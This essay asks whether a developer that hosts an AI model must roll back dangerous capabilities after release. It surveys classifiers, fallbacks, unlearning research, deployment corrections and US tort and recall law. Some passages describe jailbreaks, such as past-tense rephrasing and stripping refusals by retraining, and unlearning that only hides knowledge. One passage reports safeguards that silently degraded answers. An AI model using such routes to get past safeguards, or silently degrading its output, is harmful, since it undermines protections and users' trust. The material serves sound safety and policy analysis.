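# Does the ability to patch a deployed AI model create a duty to roll back dangerous capabilities?

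## What a developer can change in a model after release

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. A developer sets the weights by training the model on huge quantities of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, which means the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet without getting a copy of the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all work this way.

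A developer that hosts its model can change, restrict or switch it off after millions of people have started using it, a power that the maker of a kettle mostly gives up at the point of sale. Suppose that a few months after release someone finds a dangerous capability in the model, meaning an ability that could cause serious harm, such as developing cyberattacks or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Whether the developer must remove that capability depends partly on engineering, because "remove" covers several different acts, and partly on why a developer would owe this to anyone.

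### How a hosted model answers a request

When a user's text reaches the server, software adds standing instructions from the developer or from the business that built the app. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, may check the text for signs of danger. The model then computes an answer, which may go through further checks before the server sends it back. The developer can intervene at each stage, but some changes take much longer than others.

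A patch is any change to a released model or the system around it, and a rollback is a patch that restores an earlier version or removes something the model could do. The most fundamental patches change the model's weights. The developer can train the model further and put the new version on its servers, or reload an older version it has saved. Further training takes time and can disrupt other abilities. Reloading is quicker, but it only works if the older version lacks the problem.

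A model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are the easiest thing for a developer to change. They are ordinary text, and an edit can take effect from the next request. But they are a weak control because the model keeps all its abilities, and a user who finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards) can reach them again.

Classifiers are separate from the model, so the developer can retrain them without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to the company's Claude Fable models and read files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. When a classifier flags a request about offensive cybersecurity, the system can fall back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Requests in the riskier parts of biology fall back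 to Claude Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without falling back to another model. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes all of these blocks from the model's own refusals, which result from its training.

A patch can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because its own tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In August it released a version that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The update changed the classifier and left the capability that had worried Anthropic in the model. A developer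 that supplies its model through partners controls some of the servers only by contract, and this update went first to Anthropic's own apps and platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

Users may not notice a patch. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards on Fable 5 that silently altered answers when the system flagged possible distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic switched to a visible fallback. A developer that can make a model safer after release can also make it worse without telling anyone, so a duty to patch would presumably have to address whether users are told.

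The developer also controls who can use the model. It can ban an account, or require proof of identity or profession before allowing use in a sensitive field. Anthropic runs such verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give vetted researchers looser safeguards than the public. Finally, the developer can stop serving the model. For most products, withdrawal (ending the supply) is separate from recall (disabling or taking back what people already have). For a hosted model, one action can do both, because users hold nothing that works without the server. Developers also retire models this way, in a planned end to access that usually has commercial reasons and comes with notice.

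Almost none of this applies to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a host can roll out a fix to everybody, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or make their owners install an update. Websites that distribute the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. That person can also use the model without its safeguards, because classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers and a little further training can remove trained refusals.

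### Removing a capability and blocking access to it

Most of the measures above are safeguards, which keep users from reaching a capability the model still has. A developer can instead route requests to an older, weaker model that never had the capability. Ideally, the developer could remove one dangerous skill from the current model and keep everything else. Researchers try to do this through machine unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge.

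Exact unlearning would produce a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey of the field, calls this computationally infeasible for large language models, so developers use approximations. It is hard to know what an approximation has done, because a model that has stopped answering questions about viruses may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped revealing it.

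Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages, and it appeared to have unlearned Korean completely. But when the researchers trained both models further on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle did. Its weights still held something useful for Korean that tests of its outputs could not detect.

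Results from 2026 also suggest that capabilities are hard to remove after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore a model's normal medical ability. In their largest comparison, at about one billion weights, a model trained without most medical documents needed 0.10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Adding a standard unlearning method after training raised that to only 0.15 million. When the researchers instead suppressed medical knowledge throughout the original training, the figure was 2.09 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for making models forget,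 found no formal guarantee that the forgetting is genuine.

These models are small by current standards, and medicine and Korean are proxies, so the numbers will not apply directly to a frontier system. The attack in these tests also requires retraining the model, which a host can prevent the public from doing. Shallow unlearning is therefore more useful on a hosted model than on an open one, but that doesn't make the hosted model safe. An earlier review, *SoK* (2025), describes unlearned models that produced the "forgotten" material under adversarial attack.

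More robust methods need more compute or have to start earlier. Lee and colleagues found that when they trained a fresh, randomly initialised model on the outputs of an unlearned model, the unwanted skill mostly failed to carry over. A variant that damages the old weights with noise and then repairs them was as robust as full retraining on filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute. A developer can therefore remove a skill after training, but this takes close to the compute needed to build the model again. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that begins during the original training. It steers material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics largely into small separate modules, which the operator can later switch off for some users and leave on for others. In tests on models of up to five billion weights, switching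 a module off came close to never having trained on the data. But the modules have to be chosen before training begins, so there won't be one for a danger that nobody foresaw.

In late 2026, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a live model can block it within hours or days, replace the whole model with an older one, or spend heavily on rebuilding the model. It has no cheap and reliable way to remove only that capability. A demand to "roll back the capability" is therefore a demand either for better blocking or for every user to give up the newer model.

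### Why dangers come to light after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why even a careful developer won't find all this out before release. Testing misses things, and models get better after release, when outsiders find new ways to use them.

Testers miss many capabilities because they limit how much work a model can do. "The Last Ones," a simulated cyberattack from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not do it. The Decoder reports that when AISI ran frontier models on seven benchmarks, more computing raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained the most. A criminal group or a government may well use more computing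 on a single target than a tester can use on each of hundreds of questions.

Users also vastly outnumber testers, and they try odd things. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past a model's safety training, and the *International AI Safety Report* mentions a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A jailbreak reveals a hole in a safeguard, but the model already had the capability behind it. The developer may have known about the capability and relied on the safeguard to block it, which puts it in a different position from a developer that did not know.

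Outsiders also add to a released model's capabilities by connecting it to a web browser or code interpreter, wrapping it in software that lets it work in a loop towards a goal, or training it further on specialist material. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The model's weights stay the same, but agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country.

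### Deployment corrections

That paper is where the idea of a planned response to such discoveries comes from. Its authors, at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noticed that researchers had written a lot about testing models before release and very little about what to do when the tests turn out to have been wrong. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where firms prepare for break-ins in advance, and drew up a list of "deployment corrections" of five kinds:

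- User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or goes the other way and shuts out everyone except a list of approved users.
- Access frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour or on the number of applications that may use the model. These suit harms that depend on volume, such as mass disinformation.
- Capability or feature restrictions. This is the broadest group. It includes filtering outputs, shortening the amount of text the model can take in at once, ending users' ability to train it further, and trying to remove a dangerous skill outright. (The authors concede in a footnote that one of their suggested techniques, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them.)
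- Use case restrictions, which ban the model from high-stakes work or cut it off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown, which runs from pulling the model off the market to powering down the hardware or destroying the weights.

Developers can combine these changes. In the story of the destabilisation campaign, the company brings back the hourly limit but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

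The exemption matters because corrections do harm too. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could break the products that other firms have built on a model, and that in some industries people could die as a result. They expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw models as those models become embedded in other products. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then. A cautious company may also lose its customers to a less cautious one whose model poses the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues mostly propose preparing in advance, with fallback systems for critical users, contracts that list corrections as permitted acts, and exceptions to uptime guarantees so that a developer doesn't feel pressed to restore a dangerous model early.

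A developer can make these changes only while it controls access to the model, and it loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. The paper therefore advises frontier developers to keep control of access, to require any partner that holds the weights to follow the developer's decisions, and to look for other ways of getting the research benefits of openness. It also recommends that policymakers explore whether the law could require such control for high-risk models.

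The paper advises developers on what is prudent. It does not claim that a developer who can correct a model is obliged to do so, which would need a separate argument. It leaves open who should have the authority to start a correction, and it suggests legal liability for failing to withdraw a dangerous model only as one possible incentive.

### From a power to a duty

The simplest version of that argument goes like this:

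1. The developer of a hosted model can stop users from reaching a dangerous capability after release.
2. Anyone who can prevent a serious harm at tolerable cost has a duty to do so.
3. Therefore the developer has a duty to stop users from reaching it.

Premise 1 is roughly true, allowing for jailbreaks and the time a fix takes. Premise 2 is the weak point, although some moral philosophers accept something close to it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the cloud company whose data centre runs the model may also be able to switch it off. If ability were enough to create a duty, that company would have the same duty as the developer, and so would anyone else who could switch the model off. Most people think that a bystander and the person who caused an emergency have different obligations, even when both could help. So retained control, the practical and legal power to change a product after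 supplying it, seems necessary for the duty but not sufficient. There are four obvious candidates for what else is needed.

One argument for a duty to roll back dangerous capabilities is that the developer created the risk. Someone who digs a hole in a public path has to fence it, while a passer-by does not. The developer trained the model and chose to release it, which looks like digging the hole. The comparison is harder to apply when the danger appeared only because someone else wrote clever agent software, or when a rival's model can do the same thing. In the second case, the developer has added only the marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what people could already do with other tools, and it may be small.

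Another possible basis for the duty is profit from continued supply, which fits hosting unusually well. A hammer maker has finished its part once the hammer leaves the shop, but a developer that hosts its model computes every answer on machines it controls, and usually charges for it. If it carries on after learning of the danger, its conduct looks more like a repeated act than a failure to rescue, and a duty to stop doing something is easier to defend than a duty to help. It isn't obvious that the money matters here, though, since a free model would be just as dangerous. Perhaps the continued supply creates the duty, and the profit explains why the developer should bear the cost.

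A third possible basis for a duty is that the developer invited people to rely on it. A company that tells the public its safeguards work has encouraged people to take fewer precautions, and arguably must honor that assurance when the safeguards fail. But it has also encouraged hospitals and software firms to build on the model, and they have relied on it staying available. That reliance supports a duty to give notice or provide a fallback, and may count against a sudden rollback. Meanwhile, the most likely victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the product or heard of its safeguards.

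The last possible basis for the duty is that nobody else can act. Users cannot retrain a hosted model's classifiers, and outsiders often lack the information to know that anything is wrong. A cloud provider may be able to shut the model down, but only the developer can make the finer adjustments that spare innocent users. This is a good reason to choose the developer once we know that somebody must act, but it is less clear that it shows somebody must. A developer could also escape a duty that rests on this basis by publishing the weights and so losing its ability to act.

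Each of these would support a duty of different scope. A developer with a duty to prevent harm could choose how to prevent it, and a good classifier might be enough. The argument points towards withdrawing the model only where blocking fails, or where the stakes are so high that even rare failures are intolerable.

"Duty" can also mean three things. A legal duty, in the narrow sense, is one that a court will enforce on behalf of someone the product has injured. American tort law can impose such a duty after a sale, requiring the maker to warn or repair. A regulatory duty comes from a statute or official order, and an authority can enforce it before anyone is hurt. A moral duty can exist even if nobody can enforce it. A developer might act wrongly by leaving a dangerous model running even if it broke no law, or might obey an order to withdraw a model that it was morally entitled to keep offering.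 Proving a legal or regulatory duty requires a judgment, statute or order that binds the developer, while a moral duty depends on the grounds above.

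## When American tort law makes companies fix or recall products already sold

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States most of it is state law, which judges develop case by case, so the rules vary by state. Lawyers look for common ground in the Restatements, summaries of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. The 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability has one rule on warning people about a product after its sale and a much narrower one on recalling it.

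### Warning and recall

Under section 10, a seller that gives no warning after the sale is liable for the resulting harm if a reasonable seller would have given one. Bryant Walker Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, quotes the four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The seller is aware, or ought to be, of a serious danger that the product will injure people or damage property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
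- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

By a count Smith cites, more than thirty states have adopted some version of a post-sale duty, though the details vary a good deal.

Section 11 makes a seller liable over a recall only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily. In either case, the plaintiff must also show that the seller failed to act reasonably in recalling the product. Suppose a company learns that its heaters catch fire, writes to every owner, and does nothing more. If no agency has ordered a recall, section 11 gives the owner of a burnt house no claim. But a company that begins a recall and then loses half the addresses may have to pay. Smith explains that the rule covers voluntary recalls because a maker that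 expects a compulsory recall should not be able to reduce its obligations by acting first.

If a hosted model counts as a product at all, section 11 would have an odd effect on AI developers. A developer that carelessly left the dangerous version running on a partner's cloud could be liable under that section if it had announced a rollback, but not if it had never announced one.

Neither section affects a claim that the product was already defective when sold. A post-sale duty matters most when the danger was discovered later and the seller could not have been expected to know about it earlier.

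### Why courts leave recalls to regulators

Most courts that have considered the question agree with section 11. Bexis, who blogs about drug and device law from the defendants' side, lists decisions from more than thirty states and says of failure-to-recall claims, "There is no such claim." California's cases show that this is too strong. Several of the majority's reasons rest on facts about farm machinery and lift trucks that may not hold for an AI model on a server.

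Cost is the concern courts raise most often. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Reese* (2009), a Georgia appeals court observed that locating, recalling and replacing a mass-market product can be enormously expensive, and that consumers will probably pay for it through higher prices. In *Modelski v. Navistar* (1999), an Illinois court refused to make manufacturers guarantee that their old products would always meet current safety standards.

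The Restatement also raises a concern about incentives. Makers periodically redesign their products, and the new versions are often safer. If every improvement obliged a maker to recall everything it had sold before, improving a product would become very expensive, and some makers would presumably choose not to do it.

Some courts have also left recall decisions to other institutions. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), the Kansas Supreme Court accepted that a manufacturer might have to warn, but it left anything beyond that to agencies and the legislature, which it thought better able to weigh the costs and benefits. Kentucky's supreme court took the same view in *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment* (2003), pointing out that Congress had expressly given recall powers to various agencies. Agencies also have the resources to work out what recalling a particular product would achieve, the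 court said, whereas a jury mostly hears about one person injured by one machine.

New York's highest court gave a narrower reason in *Adams v. Genie Industries* (2010), a case about a lift truck. The plaintiff argued that Genie should have recalled the truck for the same reasons that it should never have sold it. The court saw no justification for a new duty on those facts. A plaintiff who can prove that much already has an ordinary claim for defective design. That reasoning doesn't apply to a danger that nobody could have discovered before the sale. The ordinary claim may then fail, leaving a post-sale duty as the victim's only basis for recovery.

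### Exceptions in California, aviation and Michigan

In California, by contrast, a jury can find a company negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a product even without a government order. Retrofitting means fixing the product while it stays with its owner. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), the standard jury instruction for these cases, the plaintiff must prove that the company made or sold the product, that it knew or should have known of the danger, and that it became aware of the defect after the sale. The plaintiff must also prove that the company failed to recall or retrofit the product, that a reasonable company in the same circumstances would have done so, and that the failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

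The instruction is based on older appeal decisions. In *Lunghi v. Clark Equipment* (1984), the manufacturer learned of injuries after its machine had been on the market for some time, and the court held that a jury could have found a duty to warn, a duty to run an adequate retrofit campaign, or both. *Hernandez v. Badger Construction Equipment* (1994) confirmed that a poor retrofit campaign can be negligent even if the original design was not defective. The strictest of these decisions is *Balido v. Improved Machinery* (1972), where the court thought a jury could reasonably find negligence even though the manufacturer had told the machine's owners about the safety problem and offered to correct it for $500. So in California, warning customers and offering to fix the product at their expense may not be enough.

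*Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) limits this. The California Supreme Court held that the maker of an over-the-counter medicine was not liable for failing to withdraw it from the market. A few studies had linked the medicine to the risk at issue, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided that it needed more research and that warnings would protect the public in the meantime. The court said that the FDA's view did not bind it but deserved serious consideration. Bexis reads *Ramirez* as rejecting recall claims against makers of FDA-regulated products. Another possible reading, taking the case together with *Lunghi* and *Hernandez*, is that a California jury may decide that a company should have fixed its product unless a competent agency has examined the same danger and chosen a lesser measure.

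*Ramirez* is more relevant to hosted models than the machinery cases are, because the company in *Ramirez* was still supplying its product, while the machinery makers had sold theirs years before. The case would help an AI developer most if an agency had examined the dangerous capability and decided that safeguards were enough, because the ruling rested mainly on a comparable agency decision.

Aircraft makers have also had to do more than warn. Smith names three decisions that scholars regard as the origin of a duty to update: *Noel v. United Aircraft* (1964), *Braniff Airways v. Curtiss-Wright* (1969) and *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979). One explanation is that aviation accidents kill many people, but Smith thinks the relationship between maker and customer mattered just as much, because aircraft manufacturers normally keep advising customers on maintenance, operation and overhaul for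 as long as the aircraft fly. In such cases the manufacturer has typically regained possession of the product after learning how to make it safer, or has kept some power to make the owner accept the improvement.

Even some courts that refuse to impose a duty to recall have left room for exceptions. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), one of the decisions courts cite most often in manufacturers' favor, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to impose such an onerous duty "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". The manufacturer had no such relationship with the machine's owner, so the court didn't have to define one. An AI developer's relationship with its customers is a very clear example if the developer runs the model only on its own servers and can close any customer's account.

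### Smith's argument from information, access and control

Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, was writing about connected cars and phones, years before chatbot subscriptions existed. He first observes that the Restatement's drafters had in mind a seller who loses track of the product after selling it. They called post-sale warnings costly and monitoring too burdensome, and imagined a company searching old sales records for its customers' addresses. Sellers now often know who is using the product and how, and can contact that person in seconds and change the product remotely. Smith calls this combination of information, access and control "proximity".

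A company's ongoing connection to its product and users weakens each of section 10's limits. A company that monitors its product in use will find it hard to argue that it could not have known of a risk. It can also identify users through their accounts and warn them on screen at almost no cost, so the burden of warning gives it little excuse for not doing so.

Smith then extends the argument from warnings to updates in two ways. The first is that "post-sale" may no longer describe anything, because a subscription or an automatic update is arguably a new sale. A court should therefore ask what the company knew and could have done at the latest transaction, not the first. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly uses "release or last update" as the date for deciding whether a developer could have foreseen an outsider's modifications. This argument looks very strong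 for a hosted model, because the developer supplies the model afresh with every answer. Someone harmed by an answer in November can base a claim on what the developer did in November, and the rules on recalling products already sold would hardly matter.

The other route accepts that there was a single past sale and relies on the continuing relationship. Smith cites Douglas Richmond, a critic of post-sale duties, who concedes that the cases support a duty to recall or retrofit if the danger is so exceptional that a warning will not protect people, the manufacturer can identify and locate the owners or users, and it can regain control of the product. The last two conditions are matters of proximity, and the host of an AI model meets them almost by definition.

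Richmond's requirement about warnings is hard to meet for some dangerous capabilities. Most product warnings go to users because users are the people at risk. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the danger comes from the user, and telling everybody what the model can do would do more harm than good. The developer could warn likely victims instead. That can help with software flaws, because defenders can repair their systems before attackers exploit them, but people can do little with a warning that a stranger may be growing a virus. American courts accept a post-sale duty to warn more readily than a duty to fix or recall, which they mostly refuse to impose, yet a fix or recall would be more useful against the worst dangers.

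Smith also draws on negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for handing a car or gun to someone they know is unfit to use it. Courts apply this rule much more readily to lenders than to sellers, because a lender keeps the right to take the thing back. Access to a hosted model is closer to a loan than to a sale. But entrustment depends on what the owner knows about a particular borrower, so it supports banning a suspicious account or asking users for identification, but gives no obvious reason to take the model away from everyone else.

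Smith acknowledges that some courts may keep rejecting a duty to update, whatever the technology. Proximity resolves the objection about the cost of finding and repairing old products. It also largely resolves the worry about incentives, because an improvement to a hosted model can reach every user at once. But it does not show that juries are better than agencies at deciding when the public should lose a product. The Kansas and Kentucky courts could point to agencies with the power to order recalls, such as the one that oversees federal vehicle recalls. Congress has given no agency a comparable general power over AI models, so a court that defers on this ground may leave the decision to agencies that lack the power to make it.

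### The burden of a fix, for a tractor and for a model

Section 10's last condition and the "reasonable company" in California's instruction both require comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. American lawyers often write this as B < P × L, a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P × L should be replaced by the expected harm the precaution would avoid. All the numbers below are invented.

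A hypothetical manufacturer has 20,000 old tractors still in use and discovers that, without a new guard, they will probably kill four more people before they wear out. At $5 million for each death, the expected harm is $20 million. The company can trace and write to half of the owners for $1 million, so no measure can prevent more than $10 million of harm. If a letter alone makes those owners 40% less likely to have the accident, it prevents $4 million of harm. Fitting the guard would prevent the full $10 million, but it would cost the company another $20 million, or $2,000 for each of 10,000 tractors, and each farmer would lose $200 of work while the tractor is in the workshop.

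Now suppose the developer of a hosted model with 5 million users discovers that the model can plan a serious cyberattack, and expects to have a safer successor ready in six months. The chance that somebody carries out such an attack in that time is 1 in 500, and the attack would do $5 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. A new classifier would cost $2 million to build and would stop 90% of the attacks, but it would also block 3 million legitimate requests, each costing the user an average of $1. The developer could instead reload last year's model, which cannot plan the attack. That would take $100,000 of staff time and remove the whole risk, but the older model is worth $4 a month less to each user.

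| Invented example | Cost to the company | Cost to legitimate users | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor: warning letter | $1 million | none | $4 million |
| Tractor: fitting the guard | $21 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Model: new classifier | $2 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Model: return to the older version | $0.1 million | $120 million | $10 million |

The tractor figures match the Restatement's division. The letter is worth sending but the guard is not worth fitting, mainly because of what the company would have to spend. Rolling back the model would cost the developer itself almost nothing. If only the developer's expenses counted, it would have to restore the older version every time someone found a danger of this size.

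But the users' losses do count. According to a description Smith quotes, the jury must decide how someone "who bore both the costs and benefits of care would have behaved". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main way to govern AI models partly because it takes more account than its rivals of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. On that approach, the harm the classifier prevents easily exceeds its cost. The rollback costs more than the harm it prevents, and it does even worse when compared with the classifier, because it prevents only $1 million more harm for about $115 million more.

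For the same attack, the developer would have to choose the rollback over the classifier only if the chance of an attack were above about 23%. If the chance stayed at 1 in 500, the damage would have to exceed roughly $575 billion. A flaw that helps someone break into company networks probably wouldn't cause that much damage, but a pandemic could. Counting only marginal risk, meaning the harm that the developer's own model adds, favors less precaution. If half of the attackers whom the classifier stops would go to a rival's equally capable model, the classifier avoids only $4.5 million of harm, which is less than its $5 million cost.

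A real developer wouldn't know P to within a factor of ten, and a jury would consider the matter only after the attack, when 1 in 500 no longer sounds small. The example also suggests that the judges' preference for agencies applies to hosted models better than their point about cost does. Once a fix costs the company almost nothing, the decision depends mostly on the loss to millions of customers who are not in court.

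### When the fix itself does harm

Crootof (2019) starts with those customers in *The Internet of Torts*, an article about companies that alter or disable people's devices over the internet. Lenders, for instance, fit cars with switches that prevent them from starting a few days after a missed payment. Drivers have reported being unable to take a child to the emergency room, or losing power while idling in an intersection. Crootof argues that existing law mostly protects the companies, through contract terms that limit their liability and give notice that they may interfere. The article proposes a new duty to interfere remotely only when it is reasonably safe. Companies would owe this duty to bystanders as well as users.

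Crootof calls this the "mirror image" of a duty to update, and supports it with the same three conditions that Smith takes from Richmond. If a company's control over a distant product is a reason to require the company to remove dangers, it is also a reason to require the company not to create them. Under this proposal, a developer that abruptly switches off a model a hospital depends on could be liable, even if it acted to protect the public.

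Under Crootof's proposal, the care required of a company depends on why it interferes. Crootof would demand more care, possibly approaching strict liability (liability without proof of fault), when a company changes its policy for its own benefit, and less when it genuinely tries to comply with new regulations or to protect users or the public. A rollback in response to a dangerous capability would normally qualify for the lower standard. It would be harder to apply that standard to silently degrading answers to hinder commercial rivals, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5. Crootof also doubts that warnings help unless they are explicit and come at almost the same time as the risk, so a general clause in the terms of service would not be enough.

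No court has to accept any of this, and Crootof was concerned with physical injuries from household devices, whereas people who lose access to a chatbot usually lose time and money. Still, the argument shows that a company's duty under tort law need not be a duty to intervene, although the recall cases can give that impression.

### Companies that give up control

If a duty rests on a company's retained control over its product, the company can escape the duty by giving up that control. An AI developer can do this by releasing a model's weights, and the maker of a physical product could do it by leaving out the wireless chip. If the law demanded less of these companies as a result, it would reward them for selling products that nobody can repair.

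Smith suggests that the inability to update a product remotely may itself be a design defect, for which the maker would be liable from the day of sale. A plaintiff would argue that the maker chose not to use a safer alternative. For an open-weight model, that alternative would be to host the model instead of releasing its weights. Smith also mentions a court that thought a doctor might in some circumstances have a duty to establish control over a patient, so a lack of control may not always excuse a defendant.

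This is a reasonable reply for cars, where the version with an update system does everything the other does. It is less convincing for open weights, because hosting would take away the benefits people value them for, such as running the model privately or altering it, and a court would have to weigh those benefits too. It is also unclear whether product liability law covers such releases at all. Ramakrishnan includes open-source release among the activities that mark the limits of its scope. An injured person might have to argue instead that publishing the weights was negligent in itself, given what the developer knew at the time.

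Section 10 and California's instruction both depend on what the seller knew or should have known, which also gives a developer some reason not to test a released model too thoroughly. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of tort liability for AI, since the public relies on developers to discover the risks. Smith draws a partial answer from criminal and patent law, where courts treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a probable wrong as if they knew about it. That rule would cover a developer that cancelled a worrying test, but probably not one that never thought of running it.

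### Product or service

Sections 10 and 11 apply to products, and the Restatement's drafters left open whether software is one. *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (Kaplinsky and Geistfeld, 2026), an interview, discusses why the question is hard to settle. For most of the twentieth century, courts could distinguish physical products from services such as legal advice. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks tangibility mattered because the manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in the object, so a court can judge the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. Early social media cases treated the content of information as a service, but the way a platform delivers it could be a product. An AI model produces only information, so on a strict reading of that test it would not be a product.

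In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. That allowed the product liability claims to proceed. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before any trial, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes the decision as extending to AI the focus on function and design that courts have applied in social media cases.

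Developments since then point in different directions. In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge coordinated a group of suits, some of them over GPT-4o, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of suits at twelve. The following month, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court was not willing to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It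 argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

The shooting suits are closer than *Garcia* to the problem of dangerous capabilities because the people hurt were not the ones using the chatbot. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, a plaintiff in such a case would do best to focus on what looks like design, such as a missing classifier or a failure to check who is asking, rather than on the text of a harmful answer, which looks like expression.

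OpenAI's position may have a drawback, though, because a developer whose model is not a product cannot rely directly on section 11, the strongest authority against a duty to recall. It would instead face ordinary negligence law, which does not require people to rescue strangers, however easy the rescue, but makes an exception for someone who created the danger. Under section 39 of a companion volume, the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, a person whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, created a continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of that conduct must take reasonable care to prevent or limit the harm. This rule fits a developer that released a model in good faith and discovered the danger later.

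Smith cites section 39 only in a footnote, to suggest that the actions of autonomous systems might create duties even when they are not wrongful in themselves. The section is an incomplete basis for a duty to roll back a model because it covers only physical harm, and most cyberattacks cause losses of money or data. A developer would also argue that a criminal attack is not a characteristic risk of releasing a general-purpose assistant, though that argument is weaker once the developer's own tests have shown that the model can do the attacker's work. Section 39 also requires only reasonable care, so a court would again weigh burden against risk, and the developer would still be free to choose a classifier over a rollback. A court might also apply the arguments from the recall cases to a service. Still, the duty under section 39 requires neither a government order nor proof that the model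 was defective when it was released.

The American Law Institute is working on these questions in a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are its reporters, the professors who write the drafts. The project will produce "principles" rather than a Restatement because there are too few AI cases to restate. When Geistfeld described it in May 2026, the first drafts still had to go to about 60 advisers, then to the institute's council and its members. The whole project was likely to take a decade, though courts may cite the drafts before then.

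Geistfeld's account of the project tied each company's obligations to what that company can control, though it did not mention recalls or post-sale warnings. Only the developer can choose the original training data, for example, while a business that builds an app on somebody else's model may be the only one able to watch how people use it. Geistfeld added that a company in a position to notice and control risky behaviour will have a duty to take reasonable care in monitoring. For the developer of a hosted model, that comes close to a post-sale duty, since there would be little point in making a company watch for dangers it was free to ignore.

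## How Tesla recalls cars by software update

Most American courts leave recalls to regulators, and Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responsibility for car recalls. Under federal vehicle safety law, a manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. It must file the report within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect. If the manufacturer denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court.

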